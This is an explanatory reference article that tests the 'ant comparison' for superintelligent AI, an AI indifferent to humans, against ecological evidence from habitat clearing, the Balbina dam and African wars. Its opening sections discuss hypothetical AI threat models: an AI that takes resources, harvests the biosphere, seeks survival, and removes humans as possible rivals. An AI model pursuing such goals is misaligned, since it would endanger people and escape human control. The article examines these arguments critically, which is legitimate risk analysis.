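# How humans treat wildlife in war and industry, and what it suggests about indifferent AI powers

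## The ant comparison and the reasoning behind it

The ant comparison is an analogy for how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might treat people. Humans kill enormous numbers of ants, mostly without hating them and often without noticing them. The argument is that an AI system as far above humans as humans are above ants could do great harm to humans with the same indifference. Writers on AI risk call such a system a superintelligence. None exists, but the worry has spread well beyond specialists. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

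Some versions of the comparison use gorillas, horses or hornets instead of ants. People have cleared forests, dammed rivers and fought wars among wild animals for centuries, and biologists have counted many of the results, so anyone can check whether powerful people who don't care about animals harm them as the comparison supposes. The claim about AI is still a guess. Because intelligence alone can't dam a river, "AI power" here means an AI system, or a group of them, that controls territory, industry or weapons.

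### The main versions

Perhaps the best-known line about AI indifference does not mention animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wrote it in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagines an AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and can therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Humans die unless the AI takes into account how this affects living things. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he writes, but it can use the atoms in your body for something else. The chapter also briefly compares humans to wolves. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works or the labour that goes into making one, and humans might be similarly unable to understand a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought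 this the closest analogy at first sight, but he warned that it does not lend itself to detailed stories.

The best-known version of the ant comparison is Stephen Hawking's. In October 2015 the physicist answered questions from Reddit users, and Max Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) reproduces the answers. A teacher had asked what to tell students who thought the danger was "evil AI". Hawking replied that the risk lies in competence, because a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at reaching its goals, which is bad for people if those goals do not match theirs. Someone who runs a hydroelectric project is probably no "evil ant-hater", but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". He reused the passage in his last book, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*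 (2018).

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used gorillas as his comparison in *Superintelligence*. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people have cleverer brains, so the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In the same way, according to the Oxford Martin School's page on the book (2014), humanity's fate would come to depend on what a machine superintelligence did. For Bostrom, whether humanity survived would depend on the machine's goals. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile in The New Yorker, reports that he sometimes contrasts the paths of two primates, one that dominates the planet and one on the edge of annihilation. In an essay carried by the radio station WUNC (2014), the physicist Marcelo Gleiser noted that some people poach gorillas while others work to preserve them.

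In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on AI and human life, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) grants that within 200 years humans might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of them easily and even inadvertently. He asks how much people worry about a hornet nest they destroy. But he does not expect this ending, because he thinks humans are too useful to AI for it to need to get rid of them.

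Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, the institute's president, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its companion site, under the heading *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable in which a new superintelligence burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, to speed up its calculations and its spread to other stars. It has no feelings about this or anything else. The parable doesn't use the ant comparison, and the reasoning has to hold up without it.

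### The argument in steps

All these versions rest on something like the following.

1. One party has far more power than another.
2. The stronger party gives the weaker party's survival no weight.
3. Both need some of the same things, such as land, water or energy.
4. So the stronger party, in pursuing its own ends, harms the weaker one without malice.

Hawking spoke of machines that might exceed humans in intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. Yudkowsky's chapter suggests that a much smaller gap would be enough for humans to lose control of their fate. Chimpanzees are very close to humans in evolutionary terms, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they got there a little earlier. On this point gorillas are a better comparison than ants, since they show that a species can lose control of its fate to a fairly close relative.

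The claim that a powerful AI would not care about people usually rests on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence can serve any goal, so an intelligent system need not be kind. Yudkowsky put this to the economist Bryan Caplan as a challenge, and Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But the thesis shows only that an indifferent AI is possible, and a kind one is possible too. Showing that the AI people actually build would be indifferent takes a separate argument about how developers make these systems and what the systems learn in training. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) tries to explain only why a truly indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth. In the discussion beneath the essay, he acknowledges that the case for human extinction also needs the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all.

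Much of the harm that indifference causes comes from needing the same resources. People are as indifferent to the microbes in deep rock as they are to ants, but most of those microbes come to no harm because hardly anyone wants the rock. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) emphasizes scarcity because human survival requires scarce resources for which AIs may have other uses. A superintelligence that controlled robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy for something else served its goals better than keeping humans alive, human survival would become unlikely.

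A biologist in the Reddit session objected to this step, writing that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured whatever reproduces most, and that nobody has bred an AI that way. Hawking conceded that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that, whatever goal a very intelligent system has, surviving and holding more resources will help it achieve that goal, so it will probably come to seek both. This argument seems sound for a system with a large, open-ended goal, but weaker for one with a modest goal that is soon complete. The comparison with animals cannot show which kind people will build.

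### Indifference, slight concern, hostility and instrumental killing

People who talk loosely about ants tend to confuse several things. *Indifference* means giving another being's survival no weight. *Slight concern* means giving it a small positive weight, enough to matter only when sparing the being requires little sacrifice. *Hostility* means wanting to harm the being for its own sake. *Instrumental killing* means killing without hostility as a means to something else, such as removing a threat or using the body. Because it is a kind of act, it can go with indifference and even with slight concern. For example, a farmer with some fondness for foxes may still shoot one that gets into the henhouse.

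These terms distinguish the familiar examples. Hawking's engineer gains nothing from the ants' deaths; they happen to be on ground the project needs. In Yudkowsky's line, the AI kills instrumentally, as people do when they fish, because the body itself is the raw material. Stock's hornets are a third case, since people usually destroy a hornet nest deliberately, because hornets sting. Soares makes a similar argument alongside the one about resources. He argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real danger to the first. Ants pose no such danger to the owner of a dam, so if this argument is right, humans are in one respect worse off than ants, because an AI would have a reason to remove them even from land that nobody wanted.

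Even very slight concern can matter. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Whether an AI would care even that much about people is disputed, as is the claim that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone.

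### What kind of harm

Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't establish how much harm would follow, and the animals in the examples have fared quite differently.

When the reservoir fills, the ants in Hawking's anthill drown. This kills individuals, perhaps a whole colony, but has little effect on the species, and ants remain among the most numerous animals on land. A drop in the valley's ant population is a *decline*, and the loss of all its ants is a *local extinction*. *Extinction* means that none are left anywhere. That happens to humanity in Yudkowsky's story about atoms, but a dam almost never does it to ants. Using the anthill to illustrate human extinction therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the flooding would not stop at one valley.

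A gorilla in a guarded reserve may live a long life and raise young, but people decide whether the reserve continues to exist. Losing control in this sense does not entail death, though writers often move quickly from one to the other. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's central claim as the loss of control over superhuman AI by default, but the outcome in the book's title is everyone's death.

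A commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about whether humans will control the universe's resources, and that warnings of certain death mislead them if humans are more likely to survive with a small share. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would be confined to the solar system with a low level of technology. But he thought that outcome improbable, and suspected that most people would find on reflection that they cared about more than pleasant lives for themselves and those close to them.

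### Gain, cost and weight

The following rule for comparing cases is a simplification made for this reference, and none of the writers above states it in this form: **a power takes a habitat when its gains exceed its own losses plus the weight it gives to the inhabitants' losses.** Its gains include the land, whatever energy or material the inhabitants' bodies contain, and relief from any threat they pose. Its losses include the labour and machines it could have used elsewhere, the harm from any resistance, and anything useful the inhabitants did for it. The researcher Katja Grace has objected to the ant comparison on the ground that humans, unlike ants, could trade.

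An indifferent power gives the animals' welfare zero weight, so their habitat survives only where taking it would use at least as many resources as it yields. A slightly concerned power gives their welfare a small positive weight. A hostile power gives it a negative weight, because it counts harm to the animals as a benefit. The example below uses three plots of land, with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

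| Plot | Gain | Cost | Indifference (weight 0) | Slight concern (weight 10) | Hostility (weight −35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley floor | 100 | 20 | taken | taken | taken |
| Hillside | 30 | 25 | taken | spared | taken |
| Bog | 10 | 40 | spared | spared | taken |

The valley floor is so profitable that only a weight of 80 or more on its animals would save it. The profit on the hillside is 5, so slight concern for the animals there is enough. The bog's animals would survive even if no one cared about them, because the soil is so poor that draining the bog costs 40 and yields 10.

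That protection lasts only as long as draining the bog costs more than it yields. If better machines cut the cost from 40 to 5, the indifferent power takes the bog, since the gain of 10 is now more than the cost. The slightly concerned power still leaves it alone, since 10 is less than 15. As taking land gets cheaper, the survival of its inhabitants depends more on somebody giving them weight, at least on land that yields little. This is one reason people who expect AI to be very capable worry so much about indifference.

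Soares in effect applies the zero-weight version of the rule to the whole biosphere. He argues that although the sun holds vastly more energy than Earth, an indifferent AI can harvest both, and that the biosphere is worth harvesting if it yields more energy than the harvesting uses. He guesses that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he is recalling an old calculation that he has not checked. His argument works if the AI has machines to spare. While machines are scarce, the AI must also count the energy they could have collected somewhere richer.

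### By-product harm

The rule covers only habitats that a power considers taking. It leaves out *by-product harm*, which is damage to bystanders whose habitat nobody decided to take. A bystander is a being that lives where a conflict or project takes place but is not a party to it. Fish downstream of Hawking's flooded anthill suffer by-product harm, because their river now runs low and cold. The flooding of the anthill itself doesn't count, because the engineer decided to flood that ground.

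At the bog's original price, the indifferent power leaves it alone and builds a smelter on the valley floor, but the fumes turn the bog's water acid. A filter costing 3 units would prevent this. The indifferent power will not buy it, because it puts no value on the animals the filter would save, and they die on a plot that the table lists as spared. A power that gives the bog a weight of 10 buys the filter.

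On the scale of a planet, side effects may matter more than any decision about land. Soares notes that an AI that enclosed the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth without touching anyone. Christiano found a simpler scenario more plausible, in which an AI economy industrialises as fast as it can, wrecks the climate, and people die from the by-products.

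## Clearing land for farms, towns and industry

Habitat conversion means turning land that wild species live on into farmland, towns, mines, reservoirs or roads. Of the ways humans harm wildlife, it is the closest to Hawking's example of a dam that floods an anthill, because the people who clear a forest usually want the land and aren't hostile to the animals. His example ends with the flood, but wildlife losses from real projects continue for decades.

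### From clearing to delayed extinction

When people clear land for farms, towns or industry, ploughing or flooding kills the animals that can't get away. The others crowd into the remaining habitat, where resident animals already hold the territories and eat the food.

Clearing usually leaves the remaining habitat in separate patches, which biologists call fragmentation. Monkeys that will not cross open ground cannot recolonise a patch where their species has died out, so each patch has to sustain its own population. Open water between patches is harder for land animals to cross than pasture or young regrowth, according to Benchimol and Peres (2015), in *Widespread Forest Vertebrate Extinctions Induced by a Mega Hydroelectric Dam*. Fragmentation now threatens the black-and-gold howler monkey. Farming and building have cut its forest into small patches, and in 2026 the International Union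 for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) moved it to "vulnerable" on its Red List of species at risk, according to a Ukrainian news report, TSN's *Земля приближается к массовому вымиранию*.

Small patches are also damaged more because a larger share of their area lies near an edge. If drying wind and heat reach 50 metres into a forest, a square patch of 100 hectares, one kilometre on each side, still has 81 hectares of undisturbed interior. A one-hectare square has none, because every point in it lies within 50 metres of the edge.

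A patch of remaining habitat may still hold a dozen animals of some species years after the clearing, but a group that small can die out through one bad season, a run of male births or inbreeding. Biologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. A survey made soon after the clearing will therefore understate the damage.

### The Balbina dam

Engineers completed the Balbina dam, in the central Brazilian Amazon, in October 1986. The land there is nearly flat, so the water spread into a shallow lake of 443,700 hectares. Benchimol and Peres estimate that the lake flooded 312,900 hectares of primary forest, while *Life history induces markedly divergent insect responses to habitat loss*, a later study of insects at the same site, gives 251,216 hectares. Nobody felled the trees beforehand, and their dead trunks still stick out of the water. The higher ground became 3,546 islands, ranging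 from about a fifth of a hectare to nearly 4,900 hectares.

Twenty-five years later Benchimol and Peres surveyed 37 of the islands and three sites in the unbroken mainland forest to see which animals were left. They looked for 35 species of medium-sized and large mammals, ground-living birds and tortoises. Observers walked 1,168 kilometres, searched for tracks, dung and armadillo burrows, and set camera traps for a total of 12,420 camera-days. The mainland sites had 34 of the 35 species. The islands had between none and 33, about 15 on average, and island size accounted for 91% of the variation in the number of species.

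To estimate losses from this, the two biologists assumed that every species had lived on every site before the flood. If so, 548 of the 1,295 populations on the surveyed islands (42%) had disappeared. Most of the islands they did not visit are tiny, and the estimate rose to 70% when they extended the pattern to all 3,546 islands. Only 25 islands, all larger than 475 hectares, were big enough to hold at least four-fifths of the species.

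The assumption inflates the higher number. One hectare of Amazon forest never had its own population of tapirs, only tapirs passing through. Many of the "lost" populations on the smallest islands were probably visitors like these, which stopped coming after the flood. The figures for large islands are more informative. Balbina caused a great many local extinctions, but it did not completely wipe out any of these 35 species, because every species found at the mainland sites was also found on at least one island.

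The operator chose to flood the valley, but nobody wanted the islands this created. They cover about 118,000 hectares, and their animals suffered by-product harm on land that the project had nominally spared. Some of the harm came much later, from people who had no part in the dam. During the severe drought of 1997–98, a fire that Benchimol and Peres attribute to a local fisherman spread through much of the archipelago. Among islands smaller than ten hectares, the seven that burned badly kept an average of 1.6 species, compared with 6.4 on the eight that did not burn.

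All this happened despite unusually good protection. In 1990 Brazil created a reserve of nearly 940,000 hectares around the lake to offset the lost forest, and hunters have mostly stayed out. Deer, peccaries and tapirs occupy more of the islands as a result, but wardens can't reconnect the islands without lowering the lake, and Benchimol and Peres expect further extinctions. At a reservoir in southern Thailand, where an invasive rat added to the damage, small mammals had almost vanished from 16 surveyed islands after 25 years.

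### How many species a given loss of land costs

Ecologists noticed long ago that larger areas hold more species, and that the number rises more slowly than the area. They usually write this species–area relation as

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant that depends on the region and the group of species, and z sets how steeply the number rises. If people convert part of the habitat, c cancels out, and the share of species that eventually disappears is one minus the remaining fraction of the habitat raised to the power z.

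A common choice for z is 0.25. If half the habitat remains, 0.5 to the power 0.25 is 0.84, so 16% of species are lost. The loss is 44% if a tenth remains and 68% if a hundredth remains. The exponent is uncertain, and *Combined impacts of deforestation and wildlife trade on tropical biodiversity* uses a range from 0.18 to 0.35 for Southeast Asian forests. The table gives the share of species lost across that range. At Balbina the exponent was 0.286.

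| Habitat lost | z = 0.18 | z = 0.25 | z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 34% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 56% | 68% | 80% |

Clearing the first half of the land eliminates relatively few species. Going from 90% cleared to 99% takes only another 9% of the original land but eliminates a further quarter of the species. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* explains that many species live only in small areas within a larger habitat, so extinctions climb as the last remnants are cleared. By the formula with z = 0.25, halving the tropical rainforest would eventually eliminate about 800 of the some 5,000 bird species that live there.

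These predictions often don't match the extinctions that biologists record. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* tries to address this problem. The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that the formula always predicts too many extinctions. A survey spreading out from one spot counts a species when it reaches the first member, but clearing land wipes the species out only when it reaches the last, which takes much more ground. Reading the curve backwards treats these two areas as the same. Hubbell and He preferred to count endemics, the species found only inside the destroyed area, since those are the ones that vanish with it.

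Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, replied in effect that both methods are useful, because the result depends on which land is destroyed first. Using the ranges of real species from three groups on four continents, they found that scattered, random destruction eliminated the fewest species, and destruction spreading outward from the middle of a region eliminated more. Destruction working inward from the edges eliminated the most, with the loss of species almost proportional to the loss of land. In that case, losing half the land would eliminate nearly half the species, rather than 16%.

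A second reply is that extinctions can take time. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* separates the species that vanish at once from those that die out later, known as the extinction debt, and a low count today may only mean that the second group is still dying out. But the plain formula may overestimate losses, because it assumes that species live only in the original habitat, and some manage well enough in fields and gardens. That assumption fits Balbina, where water covers the land between the islands, better than it fits farmland. The figures in the table are therefore rough and could be too high or too low. They are also shares of species, so they don't show whether any particular species, humans included, would survive.

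### The causes of loss today

In its 2019 global assessment, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a United Nations-backed body, ranked changes in the use of land and sea as the largest direct cause of biodiversity loss, followed by the direct exploitation of organisms (hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. Habitat loss and degradation affect more than 80% of the world's threatened mammals, birds, amphibians and plants, according to *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship*.

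In October 2025 Kristen Saban and John Wiens complicated the ranking with an analysis of 912 species that had died out in the past 500 years. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, a University of Arizona article about the research done there, reports that habitat loss was the main cause on continents, while invasive species, including the rats, pigs and goats that people had brought with them, were the main cause on islands, where most of the extinctions happened. Saban and Wiens found no sign that climate change had raised extinction rates over the past 200 years, though Wiens warned that this is no guide to the future.

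The 2026 update of the Red List classes 50,633 of the 180,090 species assessed as threatened, about 28%. The share was also about 28% in the previous year's list, which NDTV reported as 48,646 of 172,620, so most of the increase in threatened species comes from assessing more species. TSN lists 41% of amphibians as threatened, 38% of sharks and rays, 26% of mammals, 21% of reptiles and 11% of birds.

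### Mammals by weight

Species counts don't capture the fall in the total weight of wild mammals. On land and at sea combined, it fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to about 60 million today, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Over the same period, the weight of humans rose by roughly 700% and that of domesticated animals by 400%, and together they now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36% of all mammal weight, livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals at 5%.

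The historical figures are uncertain. Nature Asia describes the fall in the total weight of wild mammals since 1850 only as "more than half". Even the present estimate for wild land mammals relies on population counts for about 6% of species, although those species make up most of the weight. Our World in Data judges that wild mammals would still be well under 10% of all mammals by weight on any reasonable assumption. The decline began long before 1850, with the loss of many large animals in prehistory.

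Humans and their livestock gained more mass than wild mammals lost. Mammals on land, including humans and livestock, weighed about 250 million tonnes in 1850, less than a quarter of today's total for all mammals. Fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and high-yielding crops made this growth possible. Although humans brought in a great deal of new energy, they still displaced wild mammals because the new farms needed land. This suggests that a stronger party may displace its neighbours even when it can bring in new energy.

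Wildlife can also decline where there is no forest to clear, as in Kenya's rangelands. Between 1977 and 2016, the numbers of 18 common wild species there fell by 68% on average, while sheep and goats increased by 76%, according to *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya*. Warthog, eland, impala and several others fell by more than 70%. Cattle also declined by a quarter, and these trends alone can't show that sheep and goats displaced the wildlife.

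### Whether extinctions are slowing

In 2023 the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that whole genera, or groups of related species, were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate. They took this as evidence of a sixth mass extinction that threatened civilisation. Their data covered mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, repeated the analysis for all plants and animals on the Red List.

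Wiens and Saban found that 102 genera have gone extinct since 1500, or 0.45% of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species. More than half were birds and mammals, and 76% had lived only on islands. The worst decades were the 1870s, the 1890s and the 1900s, and the rate has fallen since. A species can go unseen for decades before anyone declares it extinct, which would make recent decades look better than they were. Adding 37 "possibly extinct" genera made some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s look worse, but the peak stayed around 1900.

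In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos and Ehrlich stood by their view, replying that collapsing populations matter more than whether a last individual survives. Ehrlich said that counting species means little "if you're losing all the insects except a small population of each one". Leah Gerber, a population ecologist who took no part in either study, defended being precise. She said people are still changing nature profoundly, but not every measure points to a mass extinction.

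Robert Cowie of the University of Hawaii and two colleagues raised a different objection, to an earlier paper in which Wiens and Saban had divided known extinctions by the total number of known species. Most of those species have never been evaluated, so the critics wanted to divide only by the number that have. For molluscs, such as snails and mussels, that gives about 300 extinctions among about 6,000 species, or 5%. Evaluators may well look first at species they suspect are in trouble, which would inflate the figure. But the IUCN found a similar share, 4%, extinct in the first worldwide assessment of freshwater molluscs, which covered 5,586 species, according to News.at's *Rote Liste bedrohter Arten*.

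The two sides disagree less than it seems. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still wipe out 30 or 40% of all species within a century. He and Saban also attribute part of the slowdown in extinctions to conservation. If they are right, the rate fell partly because people cared, so it is poor evidence of what indifferent people would have done. Past extinctions can also be a poor guide to present danger. Wiens and Saban record only one extinct amphibian genus, yet about four in ten amphibian species are now threatened.

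### Deaths that nobody decided on

Some of the killing has no purpose. Scott Loss and colleagues estimated in 2014 that vehicles kill between 89 million and 340 million birds a year on roads in the United States. Drivers don't want the birds or the air they fly in. The estimate doesn't show whether bird populations are declining, since a common species may replace such losses every spring.

A single pollutant can do much worse. In the 1990s Indian farmers began giving sick cattle diclofenac, a cheap painkiller. Vultures that fed on the treated carcasses died of kidney failure, and counts along Indian roads showed white-rumped vultures had declined by more than 99% between the early 1990s and 2007. The farmers had nothing to gain from dead vultures and did not know the drug was killing them. The invented smelter and its acid bog in the previous section also have real counterparts. The IUCN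 rates 44% of freshwater molluscs as threatened, and News.at reports that the biggest danger to them is the rapid decline of lakes and rivers through pollution and drainage.

### What people wanted

These studies classify causes but didn't measure motives, so the motive has to be inferred from who gained what. On the continents today, most of the loss comes from people wanting the land. A farmer who clears a forest gets the same field whether or not animals lived there. This is the pattern the ant comparison predicts.

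Two large parts of the record, hunting and island extinctions, differ from land clearing. Most of the wild mammal weight lost since 1850 disappeared at sea, where the total fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million. The Weizmann Institute of Science attributes this loss to industrial hunting, mainly in the middle of the twentieth century. Whalers killed whales for their bodies, which is closer to Yudkowsky's line about atoms than to Hawking's dam. On land, people still hunt wild mammals for food and trade on a scale that threatens many of them, and *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* calls direct exploitation and habitat destruction the "twin threats" to vertebrates. On islands, where most recorded extinctions happened, settlers brought pigs and goats on purpose and rats by accident, and native birds died as a by-product.

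Hostility hardly figures in any of this. The main exceptions are pests and predators, which people have often set out to exterminate.

### The ants themselves

As far as anyone can tell, ants have done better than almost any large animal. Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, but Schultheiss said the team had no idea whether that number was falling. Many other insects seem to be declining, although the data are poor and researchers disagree about the scale.

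The Red List is little help here, because only 3% of the genera of arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs, have been assessed. Among the 2,532 insect genera assessed, Wiens and Saban found four extinct, all confined to islands. The species–area relation applies to ants as well as to birds and plants, so a cleared forest probably loses some of its ant species even if the field that replaces it is full of ants.

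Human restraint has done almost nothing to keep ants abundant. People plough their colonies under, poison them and pave them over. But a colony needs little ground, and winged queens can found new ones some distance away, so ants soon return to most places where people have destroyed them. A one-hectare island at Balbina has room for many ant colonies but can't support a single tapir. Humans are large animals too, and each needs a good deal of farmland, so in this respect they are more like tapirs than ants.

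## What wars do to wildlife

*Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, by Daskin and Pringle, supposes that war increases hunting, because hungry people turn to wild meat and the law no longer stops them, but slows the clearing of land, because businesses close and people flee. If so, war might help wild animals overall by slowing the spread of farms, dams and mines. The evidence mostly supports the idea about hunting but not the one about land. Between 1992 and 2015, tropical forest disappeared two to four times as fast in areas with armed conflict as in peaceful ones, though the comparison did not account for how many people lived in each area or how easily they could reach the forest.

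Armies rarely fight over wild animals, and most of the people who harm them in these wars are trying to win a battle, earn money or get a meal.

### How war reaches animals

*War and wildlife* (Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues, 2016) reviews 144 case studies and identifies 24 ways in which conflict seemed to affect animals or their habitat, 18 of them harmful and six helpful. Ten begin with military operations, such as laying mines or feeding troops. The other 14 come from war's effects on society, such as parks losing their funding, families fleeing and ordinary trade stopping. The table lists some of the main ones.

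| Route | Effect on wildlife | Case studies (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement weakens | harmful | 67 |
| Displaced people take wood and other natural resources | harmful | 42 |
| People avoid the area | helpful | 35 |
| Displaced people hunt for food | harmful | 34 |
| Mining and logging expand | harmful | 33 |
| Mines, bombs and chemicals kill animals | harmful | 30 |
| Guns become easier to get | harmful | 29 |
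| Soldiers eat wild animals | harmful | 27 |
| Armies damage the environment as a tactic | harmful | 23 |
| Ivory and other animal products pay for war | harmful | 19 |
| Mining and logging decline | helpful | 18 |

These numbers show how often each route came up in the literature, not how many animals it killed. Few of the case studies tested cause and effect, and Gaynor and colleagues accepted interviews and anecdotes as evidence. Nearly half the cases come from Africa, and biologists who work in war zones mostly study mammals, especially elephants and apes. Only about 1% of the animal studies dealt with invertebrates, so almost nobody knows how wars affect animals such as ants.

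Still, at least one harmful route appears in 94% of the cases and a helpful one in only 33%. The only common helpful route is that people avoid places where they might be shot, as in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. But people who leave may strip the land where they settle. Refugees from Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo hunted widely for meat in Tanzania. In Colombia, the forests that guerrillas occupied stayed relatively intact, but farmers cleared so much forest elsewhere that total forest cover fell steeply.

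The harm to wildlife also depends on the kind of war. In the Middle East, weapons and deliberate destruction were the leading causes of harm. Half the cases there involved wars between states, which tend to be shorter and to use more destructive tactics than the long civil wars that dominate research on Africa. Most of the evidence below comes from civil wars in which fighters carried rifles and had few aircraft, so it may understate the harm from a war between two industrial powers.

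In a few cases people killed or threatened to kill animals to put pressure on other people. In 2007 Congolese rebels threatened to kill the gorillas in Virunga National Park if officials retaliated against their advance. Charcoal producers controlled by local militias did kill some gorillas, to try to undermine the park. Neither the threat nor the killings required hostility to gorillas, and killing them could work as a threat only because the officials cared whether they lived.

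### Africa's parks, 1946 to 2010

Case studies tend to cover places where something dramatic happened, which makes it hard to tell what war usually does. In 2018 Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle instead compared parks and reserves across Africa in a study published in *Nature*. According to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa*, Daskin went through nearly 500 sources looking for counts of the same species in the same place in at least two years. He found usable figures for 253 populations of 36 species, from antelopes to elephants, in 126 protected areas in 19 countries.

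For each population, the two ecologists calculated an average yearly growth factor, which is 1 when numbers hold steady. A herd that falls from 1,000 animals to 500 in ten years has a factor of about 0.93, a loss of nearly 7% a year. They then used databases of armed conflicts to work out how often fighting had occurred in each population's protected area between the counts.

In peaceful parks, wildlife populations were almost exactly stable on average. Daskin reports in *Wildlife declines where wars rage* that a single conflict event in two to five decades was enough to push average population growth below replacement. Where conflict was most frequent, almost every population was shrinking. Between 1946 and 2010, 71% of Africa's protected areas had at least one conflict.

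The frequency of conflict predicted the trends better than any other factor they examined. For 1989 to 2010, when the records are more detailed, they could also test the number of people killed in the fighting, and found no statistically significant effect. Drought, corruption, mineral deposits, the size of the park and the size of the animal had no significant effect either. Wildlife did better where more people lived nearby, the reverse of what the history of land clearing would suggest.

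Parks apparently lost their animals in small wars about as readily as in big ones, which suggests that most of the damage came from something almost any war brings, rather than from bullets and bombs. Daskin's explanation, which he calls an educated guess, is that conflict weakens a society's ability to protect wildlife and to pay for the protection. A few armed men on the road may be enough to keep rangers from patrolling and tourists from coming, and a deadlier war can't reduce patrols that have already stopped.

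This inference is reasonable but not proven. Deaths in remote wars are hard to count, and bad counts could hide a real effect. A collapsing state might also have both a war and a wave of poaching without the war causing the poaching. Hugh Possingham, then chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy and not involved in the study, suggested that conflicts may be a sign of broader social and institutional problems that do the harm. The study found no effect from corruption, which weakens that objection a little.

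Most populations in war zones shrank, but few disappeared. Pringle took this to mean that wildlife in most war-torn parks could recover. The data probably understate the losses somewhat, because the study could include only herds that had been counted at least twice, and biologists do much less counting in countries at war. Daskin and Pringle also expect that animals outside protected areas did worse, though they have few figures to support this.

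### What hunters in Angola remember

Statistics from 126 parks do not show who killed the animals. Carlos Peres, one of the two biologists who surveyed the islands at Balbina, helped put that question to hunters in western Angola. *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa* (Braga-Pereira, Peres and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 115 experienced hunters around two adjoining protected areas in the Quiçama region, where civil war lasted from 1975 to 2002. Franciany Braga-Pereira showed each hunter pictures of the local mammals and asked how common each had been before, during and after the war, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (highly abundant).

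By the hunters' estimates, 20 of the 26 species they could judge declined during the war. Large animals in open savannah fared worst. Elephant numbers fell by two points on the scale in savannah and by one and a half in forest, while hare numbers did not fall. In open country a hunter can see a large animal from far away, shoot it at long range and drive up to collect the meat. Large animals at Balbina had suffered for lack of room, but in Angola hunters preferred them because one carcass fed many people. When the large animals ran out, the hunters moved on to smaller prey.

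Few of the larger species have recovered. In the savannah, almost none of the large or medium-sized species had recovered when Braga-Pereira held her interviews between 2014 and 2017, at least twelve years after the war. In the forest, leopards, aardvarks and bushbuck had increased. The region once held about 8,000 red buffalo, one of the largest populations in the world, but only small groups remain in patches of forest in the south.

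Twenty out of 26 species is 77%. In their discussion, Braga-Pereira and colleagues call this a 77% depletion of the populations themselves, which looks like a mistake, because a five-step scale doesn't give animal counts.

When Braga-Pereira asked about causes, every hunter mentioned the spread of automatic rifles. About 70% cited the loss of money for anti-poaching patrols, 69% army bases inside the protected areas, and 25% refugees who had settled in the north of the park. Quiçama had seen only occasional fighting. The heaviest fighting was in eastern Angola, where biologists have since identified many populations of endangered species. The comparison is loose, since some four million people fled the east and stopped hunting there, but it fits the African finding that a war need not be intense to empty a park of wildlife.

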